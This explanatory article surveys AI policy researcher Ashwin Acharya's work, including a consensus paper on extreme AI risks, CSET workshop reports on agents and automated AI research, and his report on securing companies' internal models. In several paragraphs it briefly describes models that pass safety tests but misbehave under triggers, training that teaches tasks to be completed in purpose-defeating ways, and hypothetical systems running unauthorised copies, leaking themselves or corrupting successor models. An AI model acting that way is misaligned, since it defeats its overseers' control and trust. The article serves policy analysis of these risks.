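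The paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, but gave no calculation to support that figure. It also asked governments to require developers to register their models and report incidents, to protect whistleblowers, and to hold companies liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. It said governments should be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable systems. Until such rules existed, it said, companies should make "if-then" commitments, which set out in advance the precautions they will take if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

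Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) went further in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the version that *Science* published on 20 May 2024. The first version recommended giving regulators access to advanced models before release, while the second recommended giving outside auditors extensive access from the start of a model's development. The second version also criticised existing rules for leaving out systems still at the R&D stage, and proposed requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of ability and relax if progress slowed.

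Automatic triggers are attractive because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on them. But they work only if somebody notices that a model has crossed the line, and Bengio and colleagues warned that tests can miss dangerous abilities. They therefore wanted large safety margins, and they wanted developers to carry the burden of proof by making a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. A failure to find danger would then no longer count as proof of safety. Regulators would still need enough expertise to spot a bad argument, and Bengio and colleagues were unsure that governments could build it quickly.

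Acharya's contribution to the paper is unknown. He is 17th of the 24 authors on the first version and 18th of 25 on the second. Only the last two authors on the first version, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, are marked for equal contribution. IAPS's link to the paper lists its authors as "IAPS researcher Ashwin Acharya, among many others". His name on the paper is good evidence that he broadly supported its proposals, including licensing and the power to halt development, but little evidence that he devised any of them. With so many authors on the paper, he may also have accepted some wording he would not have chosen.

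One sentence in the *Science* version cites Acharya's earlier CSET study with Helen Toner, along with figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory, for its estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. Toner and Acharya's estimate was lower, so the range must be based more on the Observatory's figures. Any of the 25 authors could have added the citation.

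## Later work on AI systems used inside companies

Acharya's next known employer after IAPS was RAND. The Org still lists his RAND fellowship in technology and security policy as his current job, but that is almost certainly out of date, because IAPS called him an "Independent Researcher" when it published a report of his on 21 July 2025. No RAND page or publication seems to name him, so the subject and length of the fellowship are unclear.

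He also kept up his link with CSET, and in October 2024 was one of 18 authors of *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report on AI agents, which are systems that actively pursue goals. He and his co-authors knew of no agreed definition of an agent, so they treated agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it has more complex goals, works in more complex surroundings, plans and adapts on its own, and acts directly on the world.

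Acharya then co-wrote *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), another CSET workshop report, with 13 others. Its author notes describe him as "an AI policy and strategy researcher" and list no employer. That description, from January 2026, is the latest available, and no later post or publication of his has been found. He did not organise either workshop. Both reports list the other authors alphabetically by first name, so his position does not show how much he wrote.

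### The argument about internal AI systems

Acharya set out his own policy argument in two pieces he wrote with Oscar Delaney, then a research assistant at IAPS. They published a report, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, in July 2025 and a shorter article, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, in AI Frontiers on 28 August. These pieces are much better evidence of his views than the 2023 consensus paper because they have only two authors and Acharya is named first.

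Acharya and Delaney start from the fact that companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. Companies spend part of that time on safety testing, which Acharya and Delaney welcome. But a company also has a commercial reason to hold back a model that speeds up its own engineers, because selling access would give its rivals the same help. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and did not plan to release it for months.

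A rival state might find it easier to steal such a model than to build one from scratch, because the largest training runs cost close to $1 billion and need chips that US export controls restrict. An unreleased model is the better target, since a thief who waits for the public release will always be behind. Acharya had earlier argued that Americans overestimated Chinese government spending on AI. Here he and Delaney warned that China, with its superior energy infrastructure, could overtake the United States if it stole a model able to automate research.

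Their evidence that companies were poorly defended is mixed. RAND had published a scale of five security levels, the highest of which is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, and Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level two. A hacker had accessed OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 models belonging to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Both incidents show carelessness, but no one stole a frontier model in either.

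An intruder might prefer to tamper with a model. Researchers had already shown that a model can pass its safety tests and still misbehave under particular conditions. A model can also be untrustworthy without sabotage, because training sometimes teaches it to complete a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. In the July report, Acharya and Delaney write that future systems inside a company might run unauthorised copies of themselves, leak themselves to the outside, or corrupt the models that come after them.

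AI-assisted research makes these risks worse. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had about a 50 per cent chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person around two hours. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. A model that can do research is more valuable to steal, and if it has hidden faults, it could pass them on to the models it helps build. Its owner also has more reason to keep it private, so outsiders may know least about the riskiest systems.

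Acharya and Delaney did not expect companies to solve the problem alone. RAND's top security level would be too expensive for any single company and could slow its research. Some security work, such as fixing bugs in open-source software, helps competitors who have not paid for it. Good defences also take a long time to build, so a company that starts only after a breach will be too late.

A company may reasonably decide that a defence isn't worth the money, so high cost alone is not a market failure. The market fails if theft would harm the whole country and the company considers only its own losses. Acharya and Delaney point to that wider harm when they discuss theft, and it is a better argument for government action than the cost of the defence.

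Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had already published a report on internal deployment in April 2025. It focused on the risks that people might lose control of a misaligned system used in AI research and that a company might gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. Acharya and Delaney share the first concern, but they worried about foreign thieves and saboteurs rather than the company's power. The difference affects policy because tighter security protects a company from spies but can also hide what the company is doing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites both reports when discussing the harm that models can do before release.

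### Proposals and objections

The main proposal was that the US government require leading companies to disclose what their best internal models can do, how they use them and how they protect them. Acharya and Delaney answered the complaint that this would burden industry by saying that it "need not be a significant imposition" and that at least one leading company had called for mandatory disclosure. This reply is rather weak, because a large company may welcome paperwork even if smaller companies can't afford to do it.

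People with government experience raised a better objection at the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*. They said companies were already sharing information informally with agencies, and a legal duty to share it might lead companies to give their lawyers more control over what they disclosed. The law could also fix a list of questions that would soon be out of date. *The Hidden AI Frontier* does not answer this objection, though a law that required only a few disclosures would probably leave room for informal contact.

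The IAPS guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report their defences against malicious employees to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published account could show such employees how to evade those defences.

Acharya and Delaney also wanted earlier testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates models for national security risks before release, with the companies' agreement. But developers keep changing an unfinished model, so a test result can soon be out of date. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, see the same weakness in current laws, which assume a product has a clear release date. Repeated tests would help, but they would take up some of the company's time.

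To deal with the expense of security, the two authors proposed that the government share intelligence about attackers, stage mock attacks like those a hostile state might carry out, and help companies reach RAND's top security level. They did not work out who would pay. They also suggested security clearances for key staff at some companies. They had noted that strict security puts off recruits used to Silicon Valley's openness, and clearances would presumably make this worse.

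Their easiest proposal to carry out was to use the time before a model's release as an "adaptation buffer", when security firms could use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had one as good. Companies could do this without a new law, though every outside user would be another possible source of leaks.

Finally, they argued that rules made early, and scaled to what a model can do, would prevent harsher ones later. They cited nuclear power, where public hostility after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to regulations so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013. But the United States already had a nuclear regulator when Three Mile Island happened, so early rules don't reliably prevent a backlash. The comparison with biological laboratories works better, because a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens has to follow safety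 rules even if it sells nothing to the public.

### The workshop on automated AI research

In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney called increasingly automated AI research "a realistic forecast for the next few years". CSET had held a closed workshop on that prospect in July 2025, where experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society met for a day and a half.

The participants agreed that companies were already using their best models to build better ones. One company employee described generating about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made by himself. A successful researcher said AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, if the tasks were well chosen. These are only anecdotes, and Toner and colleagues also mention a study in which AI tools sometimes slowed programmers down.

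The participants disagreed about how far automation would go. In the most dramatic account, AI takes over more and more of the research, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and people eventually do almost none of the research. The same process might gradually stop if each round of research produces too little to drive another.

Others expected lasting bottlenecks, citing Amdahl's law from computer science. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating half the work therefore only doubles the speed, and automating nine tenths increases it tenfold. In another account, called the "expanding pie," progress may be very rapid but keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

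New evidence may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away facts that don't fit its view. For example, models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame the software that connects the model to the computer.

They also disagreed about whether AI that is good at AI research would be good at much else. Some thought it obviously would be. Others thought such a system would still need expensive data from each new field, or a lot of slow trial and error. If the second group is right, governments will have some time to react after AI research is automated.

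Even so, participants broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, is possible and that preparations should start now. They did not settle on strong policy recommendations. Most favoured more transparency, but they differed on whether it should be compulsory and how much should be public. The report proposes a list of things to measure, including the gap between the models a company uses and those it has released, which the authors considered especially feasible to track.

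Acharya's report with Delaney was about that gap. *When AI Builds AI* cites the report in an endnote but credits it to Delaney alone.

### Evidence from 2026

A real example of the adaptation buffer soon followed. The American AI company Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. This approach was very close to what Acharya and Delaney had proposed, although nothing indicates that Anthropic got the idea from them.

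But the six weeks before the announcement were shorter than the "months" they had based their argument on. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, while outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release (the company's own testing may have lasted longer). Their guide refers to "weeks or months". They also think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and perhaps harder. The case for guarding internal models more closely therefore depends on how much better they are than public ones, and a lead of a few weeks is worth little to a thief unless models are improving very quickly.

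AI systems appear to be improving faster than the 2025 article assumed. The article said the length of tasks they can complete doubles every seven months, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies task length by about 3.3 and the faster one by eight. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that progress on skills relevant to AI research was still rapid and was getting harder to measure.

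Changes in METR's tests can also make progress look faster. When METR (2026) adopted a new set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. These revisions made the trend steeper, even though the models had not changed.

METR also examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

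A doubling would be expected early in an intelligence explosion, but Amdahl's law also predicts one if AI has taken over half the work. Some evidence supports the second reading. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Many people inside the companies nevertheless expected automation to go much further. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that full automation of AI research was close. They asked the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" it through international coordination.

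Two US states and the European Union have begun to require the disclosure that Acharya and Delaney wanted, but the US federal government has not. The table combines the accounts by Delaney and colleagues and by Kwon and Casper.

| Rules | Duties on internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks; report on them every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Regulators receive summaries and cannot independently verify them |
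| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | As in California, and no protection for whistleblowers |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories of the code describe how they use a model, including to develop other models, and how they secure it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Coverage of purely internal use is uncertain |

The state laws also set no minimum standard for a company's plan. They require a company to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the firm, but do not define the word. Under all these rules, regulators depend largely on what companies choose to tell them.

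Although METR was an invited evaluator, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Much the same concern led Acharya and Delaney to ask for better security.
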